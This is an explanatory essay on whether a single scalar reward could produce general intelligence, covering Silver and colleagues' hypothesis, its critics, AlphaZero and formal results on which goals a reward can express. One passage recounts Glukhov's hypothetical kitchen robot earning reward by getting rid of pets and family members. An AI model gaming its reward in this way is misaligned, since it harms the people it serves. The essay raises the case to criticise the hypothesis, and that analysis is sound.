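# What evidence short of general AI could test whether scalar reward suffices

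## What it means to say that reward is enough

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that studies how a system can learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, where a reward is a number. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that the pursuit of one such number could account for all of intelligence, including perception, memory, language and social skill. If they are right, a builder of general AI needs a strong learning algorithm and a rich enough world, and can largely do without human examples, hand-built knowledge or a separate training target for each skill. Many researchers think at least one of these last three is indispensable.

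### Agents, rewards and returns

In a simple example, a small robot moves along a corridor of four squares, with a charger on the last. The agent is whatever chooses the robot's moves. Silver and colleagues count everything else as the environment, even the robot's body, with its wheels and sensors. At each step the agent receives an observation (which square the robot is on) and picks an action (left or right). The environment then produces a new observation and a reward, which is 0 at every step until the robot reaches the charger, when it is 1 and the run ends. The reward is scalar, meaning it is one number rather than a list with separate entries for speed, safety and battery life.

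A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always go right" or "toss a coin". The agent tries to find a policy that maximises the return, which is the total of the rewards still to come, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts on the first square and always goes right collects 0, 0 and then 1, so its return is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. A value function gives the expected return from each situation under a given policy. For "always go right", the values of the first three squares are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. For the coin-tossing policy, with a wall at the left end, they drop to about 0.43, 0.52 and 0.74, because the robot takes longer to reach the reward. Value functions are important for learning. The first step to the right earns nothing, but it takes the robot to a square with a higher value, so an agent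 that has estimated the values can tell at once that the step was good.

The agent is a function α that turns the history of observations and actions so far, Hₜ, into the next action: Aₜ = α(Hₜ). The environment is a function ε that produces the next observation from that history, the latest action and some randomness: Oₜ₊₁ = ε(Hₜ, Aₜ, ηₜ). Parts of the environment may be hidden, it may change over time, and it may contain other agents, including people. The agent has limited memory, and the environment keeps running while the agent computes.

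Language models start out differently, with pretraining. The model predicts each next word in an enormous body of text, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. This objective is self-supervised, meaning that the training target comes from the data itself, without anyone labeling it. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has had no reward training yet. Text supplies the right answer at every word, whereas a reward only grades the action the agent took. Because people wrote the text, the model also learns a great deal of human knowledge from it.

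### The hypothesis and its examples

"Reward is enough" (2021) mainly argues that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as "subserving the maximisation of reward". On this view, an agent perceives, remembers and plans because doing so earns it more reward in its environment. The usual alternative gives each ability its own goal: recognising objects for perception, parsing sentences or predicting words for language, and finding an equilibrium in a game for social intelligence. Silver and colleagues object that such definitions describe what an ability does without explaining why an agent would have it. The definitions also leave open how the separate abilities fit together in one agent.

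The leading example in "Reward is enough" is a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To keep hunger low, the squirrel must tell good nuts from bad, control its body well enough to gather them, plan where to hide them, remember the hiding places, and mislead other squirrels about where they are. Memory and bluffing need no separate reward, because the squirrel's world is hard enough that it needs them to stay fed. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would likewise need language, to predict future mess from conversation, and enough social skill to persuade small children to make less mess.

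Silver and colleagues claim that the abilities arise as by-products of maximising a reward that does not refer to them, and that many different rewards would produce them. This is much stronger than claiming that a designer could pick a new reward for every ability. They acknowledge that the weaker claim would be trivial, since an agent that maximised a reward for grammatical sentences would produce grammatical sentences.

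Silver and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly reward of +1 for each round pebble an agent collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent would have to recognise and handle pebbles, find its way to pebble beaches, and understand how waves and tides move pebbles. It could do better by persuading people to help, using vehicles, quarrying and shaping new pebbles, inventing technology for the purpose, or building a corporation that collects pebbles. On this basis, they suggest that the emergence of intelligence may be "quite robust" to the choice of reward. A squirrel that maximised survival time, or minimised pain, would also have to see, move and manipulate things.

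All of this depends on how rich the environment is. In the corridor, the robot learns only to go right from a reward of +1. Lecture slides from McGill University, also titled *Reward is Enough*, present the paper as a thought experiment and describe the natural world as rich enough, but not most of the environments that reinforcement learning researchers use. The pebble story also depends heavily on the word "maximise". An agent could collect pebbles steadily by walking up and down one beach. It would have to found a corporation only if it had to collect as many as possible, and whether any learner would get that far is a separate question.

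### The conjecture about learning

Silver and colleagues separate their hypothesis from a conjecture about learning. The hypothesis does not specify how an agent comes to maximise reward, so evolution might have shaped the agent, or an engineer might have written its behaviour by hand. The conjecture is that a strong enough reinforcement learning agent in a complex enough world will, in practice, come to behave with sophisticated intelligence. If the conjecture holds, it offers what they call a complete pathway to artificial general intelligence.

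The argument starts from the premise that no agent can store all the knowledge it might need. An early human might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, might hunt or farm, and might go blind or deaf, and each of these lives requires different knowledge. Behaviour fixed in advance therefore can't cover every case, and the agent has to keep adapting. An agent that can always improve its return must eventually develop whatever abilities its environment keeps requiring.

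Silver and colleagues don't specify how long "sooner or later" might be, and they offer no guarantee of sample efficiency (how much experience the agent will need). How fast and how far abilities emerge will depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and the agent's inductive biases (its built-in tendencies to favour some solutions over others), and they grant that environments can be constructed in which learning fails. For practical support they cite AlphaZero, which mastered Go and chess by maximising wins, and agents that learned Atari games and robotic grasping. They concede that these tasks are far narrower than the world an animal faces.

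The hypothesis and the conjecture can fail independently. If a learner in a rich environment stops improving before it collects much reward, that counts against the conjecture but not the hypothesis, because the learner never maximised reward. It would count against the hypothesis if an agent collected nearly all the reward available in a rich environment but lacked, for example, any understanding of other agents. Most experiments train a learner and observe what it learns, so they mainly test the conjecture.

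Despite its title, the paper allows the agent to learn from more than the reward number. In response to the worry that a single number provides too little information, Silver and colleagues say that an effective agent may also use other signals in its experience. For instance, it may learn to predict what it will observe next and use those predictions to plan for more reward.

### The older reward hypothesis

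An earlier idea, the reward hypothesis, has a confusingly similar name. It holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) credits it to Richard Sutton, who also co-wrote the 2021 paper. The reward hypothesis concerns what a reward can express, whereas the 2021 hypothesis concerns what happens to an agent that pursues any one reward. Silver and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing the two.

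Someone could accept the reward hypothesis without accepting that reward is enough, or the reverse. They might think that some human goals can't be captured by a single number and still expect an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles to become highly intelligent. Or they might think that every goal can be expressed as a reward, but that pursuing most of them would produce little intelligence. The two claims are easy to confuse because, as Bowling and colleagues point out, the reward hypothesis matters far more when combined with the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world, which Silver and colleagues also quote. If intelligence is about achieving goals, and every goal is a reward to maximise, then solving reinforcement learning is sufficient for building AI.

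### What the rivals think is missing

Peter Vamplew, who works on multi-objective reinforcement learning, objects to the 2021 claim by Silver and colleagues that a scalar reward is enough. He argues that an agent with conflicting needs should receive several rewards at once. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also cautions against using a single number, because it rules out goals that an agent cannot compare or measure on a common scale. Silver and colleagues hold that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives.

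Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that an agent has to learn how the world works mostly through self-supervised prediction, with reward contributing little. In his analogy, as *How did large language models get that way* recounts it, unsupervised learning is the bulk of the cake of intelligence, supervised learning is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. Silver and colleagues reply that prediction helps an agent understand its experience but gives it no principle for choosing actions, so prediction alone cannot be enough. That is correct, but LeCun's view also includes reinforcement learning. The two camps disagree about whether an agent trained to maximize reward would learn how the world works without a separate prediction objective.

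A third position holds that human data is the missing ingredient. Its clearest statement comes from within the reinforcement learning community, in an April 2025 essay by Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI. *The Second Half* divides the field into algorithms, environments and priors, which are the knowledge or bias an agent has before it starts learning a task. According to Yao, OpenAI originally planned to turn the digital world into an environment and solve it with good algorithms. The plan produced agents for the video game Dota and for robotic hands, but it never came close to an agent that could use a computer or browse the web, and skills from one domain did not transfer to another. In Yao's account, the agents lacked the general knowledge that a model learns from text.

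People who cite Yao's essay sometimes leave out its point that pretraining on text was not enough by itself. In 2019 Yao trained an agent for text-based games on top of GPT-2, an early language model. The agent still needed millions of steps of reward training to improve at a single game, and what it learned did not transfer to new games. In Yao's account, agents generalised once they could also reason in words before acting, because reasoning let them apply their knowledge from pretraining to unfamiliar situations. Yao writes that with the right prior and environment, the learning algorithm "might be the most trivial part".

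This first-hand account deserves weight, but it is not a controlled comparison. Pretraining brought human knowledge, far more computation and a new kind of model at about the same time, and the games OpenAI used earlier were much simpler worlds than the one Silver and colleagues have in mind. They object to human data because it limits what an agent can do, just as a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

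The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued for innate knowledge, such as a basic grasp of objects, space and cause that exists before learning begins. In the 2021 paper, Silver and colleagues accept that some knowledge cannot come from experience, since a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it can learn about lions. They expect innate knowledge to make up a smaller share of the total as environments grow richer and lives longer. Sutton had gone further in his short 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, the essay argued that the biggest advances came from machines that combined massive computation with minimal built-in knowledge, while researchers kept trying to force their own intuitions into the algorithms. The disagreement with Marcus is therefore about how much knowledge has to be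 innate, and whether people or an outer search process should supply it.

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who come from research on evolutionary algorithms, doubt that pursuing a fixed objective is a good way to reach ambitious discoveries. They argue that the steps towards such a discovery seldom resemble it, so a search that keeps only what raises its score will discard the steps it needs. They propose searching for novelty instead. Both sides cite natural evolution as an example. Silver and colleagues view it as maximising reproductive success, which they regard as one possible reward among many, whereas Stanley and Lehman view it as a process that kept producing new forms without aiming at any of them.

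### Where the matter stands in 2026

Developers of the leading language models pretrain them on text and then train them further with rewards, some based on human judgements and some on automatic checks, such as whether an answer is correct or a program runs. This is the recipe that Yao described, and it has been very successful. Its success does little to settle the dispute, because one side can point to the pretraining on text and the other to the abilities that improved after training with rewards.

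Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that the balance should now shift towards reward. They describe three eras. In the era of simulation, reinforcement learning agents mastered backgammon, Go, poker and StarCraft, but Silver and Sutton concede that these agents never progressed from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to the open-ended problems of the real world. In the era of human data, agents gained breadth but lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves, and Silver and Sutton think that human data good enough to improve a strong model is running out. In the era of experience, agents would learn mainly from data they generate by acting over months or years. Physics World reports that Silver made a similar case at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, objecting that giving a machine existing human knowledge doesn't explain how it could learn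 to solve problems for itself.

Silver and Sutton prefer grounded rewards, which measure consequences such as a user's resting heart rate, an exam result or the strength of a new material. If an expert instead reads a health assistant's advice and rates it, the rating is a human prejudgement, and the assistant can never discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. A person can still supply a grounded reward by eating a cake and reporting that it was tasty, but a rating from an expert who only reads the recipe is not grounded. A neural network could combine grounded signals into one scalar reward according to what the user has asked for, and the user's satisfaction could be used to correct the combination over time.

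The essay is more guarded about the hypothesis than the 2021 paper. Silver and Sutton write that there is "an argument" that a single grounded signal may be sufficient for broad capability, but they add that an agent devoted to one signal does not look like a general-purpose system that users can steer. Both have since started companies in support of the programme. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, as *Learning from experience* (2026) notes, and Sutton cofounded Oak Lab, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

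The essay's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. That is a thousand generated proofs for every human one, but the ratio doesn't show how well the system would have done without the human proofs. A footnote widens the hypothesis further by allowing environments that include human interaction and rewards based on human feedback. Under this broad reading, a great deal of human knowledge can reach the agent through its environment, so anyone testing the hypothesis has to decide beforehand how much to allow.

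## Stating the claim so that evidence can count against it

The data scientist Herbert Roitblat doubts that the 2021 hypothesis is definite enough to be wrong. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, he calls it "so vague as to be almost meaningless", and circular. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as a flexible ability to achieve goals, and they measure success by the reward collected. Their claim that maximising reward produces intelligence is therefore close to saying that achieving goals produces the ability to achieve goals. Roitblat compares this to the Molière character who explains that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

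Silver and colleagues concede that a designer could choose a reward to induce any behaviour. An observer can therefore watch an agent do anything and afterwards name a reward that it was maximising. Roitblat recalls that Noam Chomsky criticised B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who tried to explain language through rewards, for reasoning this way. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner assumes that they were once rewarded for saying that word in response to some feature of the painting. He could have explained "crooked" or "let's get some lunch" in the same way.

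The replies to Roitblat mostly miss this point. A reader commenting under the TechTalks article calls Roitblat's argument a straw man, because neither Skinner nor the DeepMind group thinks that a brain starts out blank. That is fair to Skinner, but it doesn't make the hypothesis any less vague. The education researcher Stephen Downes answers that neural networks have always eventually performed the tasks that critics making this kind of argument said they couldn't. That record is good, but many of those networks learned from labels or human text, so it doesn't show what reward alone can do.

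A better answer to the circularity is to fix the reward before the experiment starts and measure the abilities without using that reward. For example, an agent that has spent its life collecting pebbles might fail a memory test with no pebbles in it.

### Provisions that protect the claim

Even with the reward fixed, Silver and colleagues leave defenders of their claim several ways to explain a failure. They don't guarantee sample efficiency, so a defender can say that an agent that learned nothing useful in a billion steps needed more steps. They also define a good agent as one that succeeds in maximising reward, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms", so a defender can always blame the algorithm.

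"Reward is Enough" sets no time limit on learning and no ceiling on the innate knowledge that artificial agents would receive "by design", although it predicts that the agent's capacity and the difficulty of constructing useful knowledge will limit the latter. If reward alone fails, a defender can also point out that the agent may learn from other signals, such as the behaviour of other agents. Each provision is reasonable, since animals are born knowing things and a theory of intelligence need not predict how long learning will take, but together they let a defender explain away almost any result.

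Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, illustrates this with the kitchen robot from the 2021 paper, whose only reward is for cleanliness. The robot might earn the most reward by getting rid of the utensils, pets and family members that make the mess. A defender can still keep the single reward by adding constraints to the reward function, the environment or the robot's innate knowledge. But a person has to think of each constraint, and would have to think again when the family had a new pet or child.

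Glukhov goes too far in concluding that the hypothesis is false, because a robot that could dispose of a whole family would need considerable perception and planning. The example does show that a reward may not produce the particular ability someone had in mind. Silver and colleagues expect the robot to learn to persuade children to make less mess, but it will learn this only if there is no easier way to keep the kitchen clean. Anyone who predicts that an environment will require some ability should first look for ways to earn the reward without it.

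### Four claims that can fail separately

The idea that reward is enough combines at least four claims, and an experiment can refute one of them without touching the rest.

The expressibility claim, Sutton's older reward hypothesis, is that a designer can write any goal as a single reward. Bowling and colleagues work out which conditions a goal must satisfy for the claim to hold, without affirming or refuting it. A coherent goal that no single number could represent would refute the claim, and would be a problem for people who want to give an agent their own goals.

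The emergence claim is that agents develop abilities nobody trained them to have. Testing it requires an ability that the reward does not specify and that the agent lacked at the start. It also helps if the claim's supporters did not choose the ability. *Reward is enough* discusses knowledge, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation and imitation, then extends the argument to intelligence in general. *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?* (2021) treats this as an induction from a list and examines whether reward could also lead agents to do something not on the list, namely design other reinforcement learning agents.

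The feasibility claim is that learning succeeds with an amount of experience and computation that someone could supply. No result can count against this claim until the tester sets a limit on those amounts. For example, a tester might give the reward-only agent ten times as much computation as the agent it is compared with, and count it as a failure if it is still behind and has stopped improving. The second condition matters because a low score may only mean that the agent learns slowly, whereas a flat learning curve suggests that more time won't help.

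The last is the robustness claim, that many different rewards lead to much the same abilities. The obvious experiment is to train copies of one agent in one world with unrelated rewards, then give them all the same tests. If only a few carefully chosen rewards produce capable agents, those agents owe much of their ability to the designer's choice of reward.

### The strict and permissive readings

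The emergence and feasibility claims also depend on what the agent may learn from besides reward. Under the strict reading, reward is the only signal that trains the agent. Under the permissive reading, reward is the agent's only goal, but the agent may also learn by predicting its own experience, such as what it will see when it turns its head. Both readings exclude human data and labels.

The title of the 2021 paper suggests the strict reading, but the text supports the permissive one. An experiment that refuted the strict reading would therefore leave most of the paper unaffected. It would still be worth doing, since many people take the title literally.

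Separating the strict and permissive readings resolves some of the dispute. In a LessWrong post also titled *Reward is not enough*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that Silver and colleagues conflate two ideas. If reward maximisation is only an outer loop that designs the agent, as evolution designed animals, the hypothesis is trivially true, since humans exist. If it describes how the agent learns during its own life, the hypothesis is interesting but, in Byrnes's view, wrong, because the agent would also need parts that reward does not train directly, such as self-supervised learning. Byrnes expects the reply that such a system would still be reinforcement learning, only more sophisticated, and does not object to that. So on self-supervised prediction, Byrnes rejects the strict reading but may well accept the permissive one.

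Both readings concern learning within one agent's lifetime. Anything that an outer search contributes, including whatever evolution contributed to animals, enters as innate knowledge.

### A rule for counting extra signals

A tester also has to decide what an agent received besides reward. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, provides a useful starting point by writing cognition as a function of four things:

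cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats for representing information, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have r and k at zero and a at a bare minimum, such as an operation that adjusts the network's weights in response to reward. No real system can be quite that blank. Marcus cites results in learning theory showing that every learner must start with some algorithm and some way of representing its input, and that these choices affect how it generalises. Since no agent can start with nothing, the rule can instead require a full list of what the designer supplied.

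A workable rule has three parts:

- If something changes the agent during training, and the agent could not have computed it from its rewards and what it already had, it is an extra signal.
- If the agent has something before training, and the designer would have to change it for a different task, it counts as a prior.
- Anything that records what people did, wrote or thought the agent should do is human data, wherever the agent meets it.

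Researchers can still use an agent with priors to test either reading, but they should not credit it with discovering what its designer supplied.

Neither reading permits text pretraining, because the text is human data. The third part of the rule also covers text that the agent finds for itself. Silver and colleagues rightly include teachers and libraries among the experiences that shape a human brain, but a designer allowed to put a library in the agent's world could put the whole internet in that library.

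Demonstrations by people fail for the same reason. But under the permissive reading, an agent may learn by predicting what other artificial agents will do if those agents also learned without human data. Their behaviour then contains no human knowledge.

Hand-shaped rewards are harder to classify, because reward is still the only signal. Suppose that the designer of the corridor robot from the previous section gives it 0.1 for every step to the right. The robot still learns from reward alone, but the designer has built the route into the reward. A reward for a step towards the result should count as a prior, because the designer had to know that the step would help, but a reward for the result itself should not. Silver and colleagues suggest that a person might judge the kitchen robot's work by occasional inspection. This adds no prior if the person scores the finished kitchen, but it does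 if they score how the robot holds the sponge. Glukhov's constraints also count as priors, whether the designer puts them in the reward, the environment or the robot.

Of these items, the two readings differ only on predicting the agent's own observations. The strict reading rules this out because it is an extra signal, while the permissive reading allows it. Both allow predicting future reward, because the rewards supply the right answers.

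A supplied simulator is a prior if the agent can consult it before acting to see where each action would lead. This prior is very valuable because the agent never has to learn how its world works. A simulator that serves only as the agent's world is an environment like any other.

Architecture counts as a prior to the extent that someone fitted it to the task. A network design that researchers fix before choosing the tasks is part of the general learning algorithm, but one whose layout matches a game board is not. Marcus points out that the number of layers, the learning rate and the number of training examples are also built-in choices, though researchers seldom describe them as innate. He also worries about unpublished failed designs. If a team tries fifty architectures on a task and reports the best one, the selection has built some knowledge of the task into the design.

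### What each side predicts

Among the rivals, LeCun puts prediction first, Marcus wants innate structure, Yao stresses human data, Vamplew wants several rewards, and Stanley and Lehman want to search for novelty.

Vamplew's position is the easiest to turn into predictions. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) assess which of the abilities discussed in *Reward is enough* a scalar reward can produce. They agree that it can produce knowledge, learning and imitation, and they note that reward-maximising agents have already developed simple languages. They doubt that it can produce the full range of human language, in which a speaker may want to persuade someone without losing their trust. They also expect an agent trained on a single scalar reward to struggle when that reward changes, because it has no basis for adapting to a different one. An agent that receives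 several rewards can learn about each of them, including those that don't matter yet.

Vamplew and colleagues admit that an agent with a scalar reward might construct several internal rewards. Both sides could claim such a result as support. Under the counting rule, internal rewards count as the agent's own achievement if it developed them and as priors if the designer wrote them.

Few of these researchers have stated their predictions in the form used in the table below, so most entries are inferences from their positions. The last column marks the tests where everyone expects the same result.

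| Test | Strict reading | Permissive reading | Main rivals | Do the predictions differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try to write many human goals as single rewards | Nearly all can be written | Nearly all can be written | Several rewards: important goals need more than one number | Yes |
| Measure how much experience a reward-only agent needs in a rich world | A feasible amount | Perhaps too much | Prediction first: far too much | Yes |
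| Remove observation prediction and keep the reward | Same final ability | Slower learning, perhaps less final ability | Prediction first: most of the ability disappears | Yes |
| Remove the reward and keep only prediction, with no human data | No basis for choosing actions | No basis for choosing actions | Prediction first: no basis for choosing actions | **No** |
| Train a base model with rewards and see if its scores rise | They rise | They rise | Human data: they rise | **No** |
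| See if reward training lets a base model solve problems that it never solved in many attempts | Yes, with enough training | Yes, with enough training | Human data: rarely | Yes |
| Put agents together without human data and look for simple signals | Signals appear | Signals appear | Several rewards: signals appear | **No** |
| Look for rich language and social skill in the same setting | They appear if the world is rich enough | They appear, probably sooner | Several rewards: little beyond simple signals. Innate structure: little without built-in concepts | Yes |
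| Change the reward after training | The agent reuses its abilities | The agent reuses its abilities | Several rewards: an agent trained on one number adapts badly | Yes |
| Train copies on unrelated rewards in one world | Similar abilities | Similar abilities | Several rewards: abilities depend heavily on the rewards chosen | Yes |
| Run one agent for a very long time | New abilities while the world demands them | New abilities while the world demands them | Novelty: progress stalls under a fixed objective | Yes |
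| Examine how brains learn | One teaching number | One number plus prediction | Several rewards: several teaching signals | Yes, but brains may not show what is sufficient |
| Master a board game with supplied rules and search, but no human games | Superhuman play | Superhuman play | Innate structure: superhuman play | **No** |

The tests marked "No" include some of the best-known successes of reinforcement learning, but even an impressive result can't favour one view over the others if they all make it about equally probable. A base model has already learned from human text, so it falls outside both readings. The two tests on base models can therefore show what reward adds to human data, but not that reward would have been enough without it.

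Removing observation prediction is the best way to test the strict reading against the permissive one. It wouldn't do much to test Marcus's view, because he could accept either result and still credit the architecture. To test his view, researchers would have to remove built-in structure and keep the training signals the same.

Glukhov makes an unusually definite prediction about codes that protect messages from errors. The simplest method is to send the same signal several times, and Glukhov accepts that optimisation could find it. Block codes are much more efficient, and work by adding a short summary to each block of data that the receiver can use to correct mistakes. Glukhov thinks no agent trained on a single reward could invent them, however complex it was. An agent that met the strict reading and came up with a block code would prove him wrong, but a language model that produced one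 would not, because its training data probably included descriptions of them.

### AlphaZero as evidence

Silver and colleagues rely heavily on AlphaZero, whose designers recorded what they had built into it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself, starting from random play and seeing no human games. The reward came only at the end of each game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

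Learning works as follows. A neural network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability p for each move, and a number v that predicts the final result. Before each move, the program uses these to guide a search. It plays out 800 short simulations from the current position, favouring moves that look promising and that it has not yet tried often. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's first guess. The program picks its move from π. When the game ends with result z, training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

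l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the result. If the network predicted 0.2 and the program won, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search, so the network gradually learns to choose, without searching, the moves it previously needed a search to find. The third term keeps the weights small.

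By the counting rule, AlphaZero satisfies even the strict reading. It used no text, demonstrations or shaped rewards, and it did not learn by predicting its observations. Its network was also trained to match the search probabilities π, but the program computed these from its own network and the rules of the game, so they are not an extra signal.

But the program did have priors. DeepMind gave it perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to simulate moves ahead during its search. The designers also built in the search procedure, matched the network's inputs and outputs to the shape of the board, added special inputs for castling and repeated positions, and scaled the random exploration to the typical number of legal moves in each game. Some of this probably mattered little. When Silver, Hubert and colleagues replaced the board-shaped encoding of chess moves with a plain list, training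 was slightly slower and the final result was almost identical.

Critics mostly point to these priors. Roitblat attributes AlphaZero's contribution largely to the human intelligence that went into its design, since nobody expected the program to discover that it was playing a game or that players take turns. Marcus compares AlphaZero with DeepMind's earlier Atari agent, which had no rules, no search and no special representation of each game. He assumes that the Atari agent could not have mastered Go and infers that the added structure explains part of the difference. This is plausible, but he reports no experiment that tried the Atari agent on Go.

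Roitblat overstates the case. Other programmers also had the rules of chess and the same general kind of search, but Silver, Hubert and colleagues note that chess programs built on such search had been much weaker than conventional ones. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, though it examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. A good part of AlphaZero's strength must have come from what the network learned through self-play.

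AlphaZero provides almost no evidence about expressibility, because the goal of a board game is already a number. It gives real but narrow support to the emergence claim. The program discovered on its own the twelve chess openings that people play most often, and Silver and colleagues say it also learned about piece mobility and king safety. Nobody rewarded any of these separately. But DeepMind built in the ability to look ahead, which most people would call planning, so that ability did not emerge from the reward.

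There is strong evidence that learning from scalar reward is feasible in board games. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of chess training and finished training in nine, using about 5,000 specialised processors to generate games. It played 44 million games in those nine hours, which would take a person about 12,000 years at ten games a day. This much practice was feasible only because a simulated game takes very few resources, and a kitchen robot can't practise that way in a real kitchen.

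The result also counts against the view that superhuman play requires human examples. Marcus quotes DeepMind's report on AlphaGo Zero, the Go-only predecessor of AlphaZero, which found that learning from reward alone took a few hours longer than learning from expert games but reached a much higher level. The result doesn't refute Yao's argument about human data, which concerns agents that work across many domains. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, and as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. Marcus would extend the result only to similar games, with two players, no chance and no hidden information. Such games also have a reward that is hard to cheat, a point that a reader's comment on *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment* makes about the successes of pure reinforcement learning in general.

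Robustness is the claim that AlphaZero tests least. DeepMind changed the game but always based the reward on the result, so the experiments don't show whether another reward would have taught the program the same things. Researchers could easily test this by keeping the rules of chess and rewarding one copy for winning, another for capturing pawns and a third for losing as quickly as possible, then checking whether all three had learned to judge when a king is safe.

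## Which goals a single number can express

AlphaZero's designers could easily turn their goal into a number, because every game of chess ends in a win, a draw or a loss. Most goals are vaguer. Bowling and colleagues give the example of an autonomous taxi that should be safe, be punctual and use little energy. The expressibility claim holds that someone could write even this goal as a single reward. Researchers can test the claim with mathematical proofs, without training an agent.

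### From preferences to a number

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when one number per outcome is enough to represent a person's preferences. The preferences cover lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and they must satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
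- Transitivity: someone who prefers an apple to a banana, and a banana to chocolate, also prefers an apple to chocolate.
- Independence: suppose two coins both pay chocolate on tails, but one pays an apple on heads and the other a banana. Someone who prefers apples to bananas prefers the apple coin, however the coins are weighted.
- Continuity: if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

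The continuity axiom lets us assign a number to each outcome. If the apple has a utility of 1 and the chocolate 0, and the person is indifferent between a banana and a 70% chance of an apple (with chocolate otherwise), then the banana has a utility of 0.7. The utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the person always prefers the lottery with the higher utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a utility function exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all four axioms. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every utility and adding 5 leaves the preferences unchanged. Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 therefore means nothing until someone connects it to preferences.

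Completeness fails for anyone who can't compare two values, such as justice and mercy. Transitivity often fails for groups. Suppose three people rank three answers as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows why no scalar reward can fit a cycle like this. The differences r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) always add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. The problem can affect anyone who trains a single reward model on the pooled judgements of many people.

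### From utility to reward

Bowling and colleagues apply the theorem to histories of observations and actions. If preferences over histories satisfy the four axioms, every history has a utility, and the reward for each step can be defined as the change in utility from that step. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. In this weak sense, the reward hypothesis holds for every goal that satisfies the axioms.

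However, such a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Researchers normally use a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's current state, its action and the next state. A reward for reaching a charger is Markov, but a reward for reaching it by a different route from last time is Markov only if the state includes the last route.

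For a Markov reward to exist, preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. It concerns what happens to a preference between two histories when the same step t comes before both. The step may weaken the preference by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, but it may not reverse it. If γ(t) is 1, a traveller who faces a coin toss between a good holiday and a bad one, and must spend a night in an airport hotel before one of them, does not care which. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when their utility has the form

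u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t·h is the history h with step t in front, and r is a Markov reward. This is the ordinary discounted return, except that the discount may vary from step to step.

A preference for variety violates the fifth axiom. Someone may usually prefer curry to pasta, but prefer pasta tomorrow if they have curry tonight. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) sets out axioms for preferences that depend on the past, as a first step towards replacing the full history with a smaller state.

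### Tasks that defeat every Markov reward

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found goals in very small worlds that no Markov reward can express. They imagine a designer, Alice, who must use a reward to convey what she wants to a learning agent, Bob. Alice might specify a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each kind of task, they prove that there are cases in which no Markov reward works.

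One of their examples has two states and two actions, and Alice accepts only policies that choose a different action in each state. For instance, a robot might alternate between two rooms regardless of its actions, pressing a red or a blue button in each. Alice accepts red-then-blue and blue-then-red, but not the same colour twice. A Markov reward assigns a fixed value to each button in each room. Together, the two acceptable policies press each of the four buttons once per round, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so both pairs have the same combined return. If each acceptable policy returns 10, the unacceptable ones return 20 together, so at least one of them returns 10 or more, and the reward fails to rank both acceptable policies above it.

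A similar problem arises if Alice wants Bob to keep moving in one direction across a grid but doesn't mind which. Both problems disappear if the state includes the previous action, because Alice can then reward Bob for changing or repeating it. Bowling and colleagues trace the two-state failure to the fifth axiom, because the better action in one state depends on what the agent did in the other.

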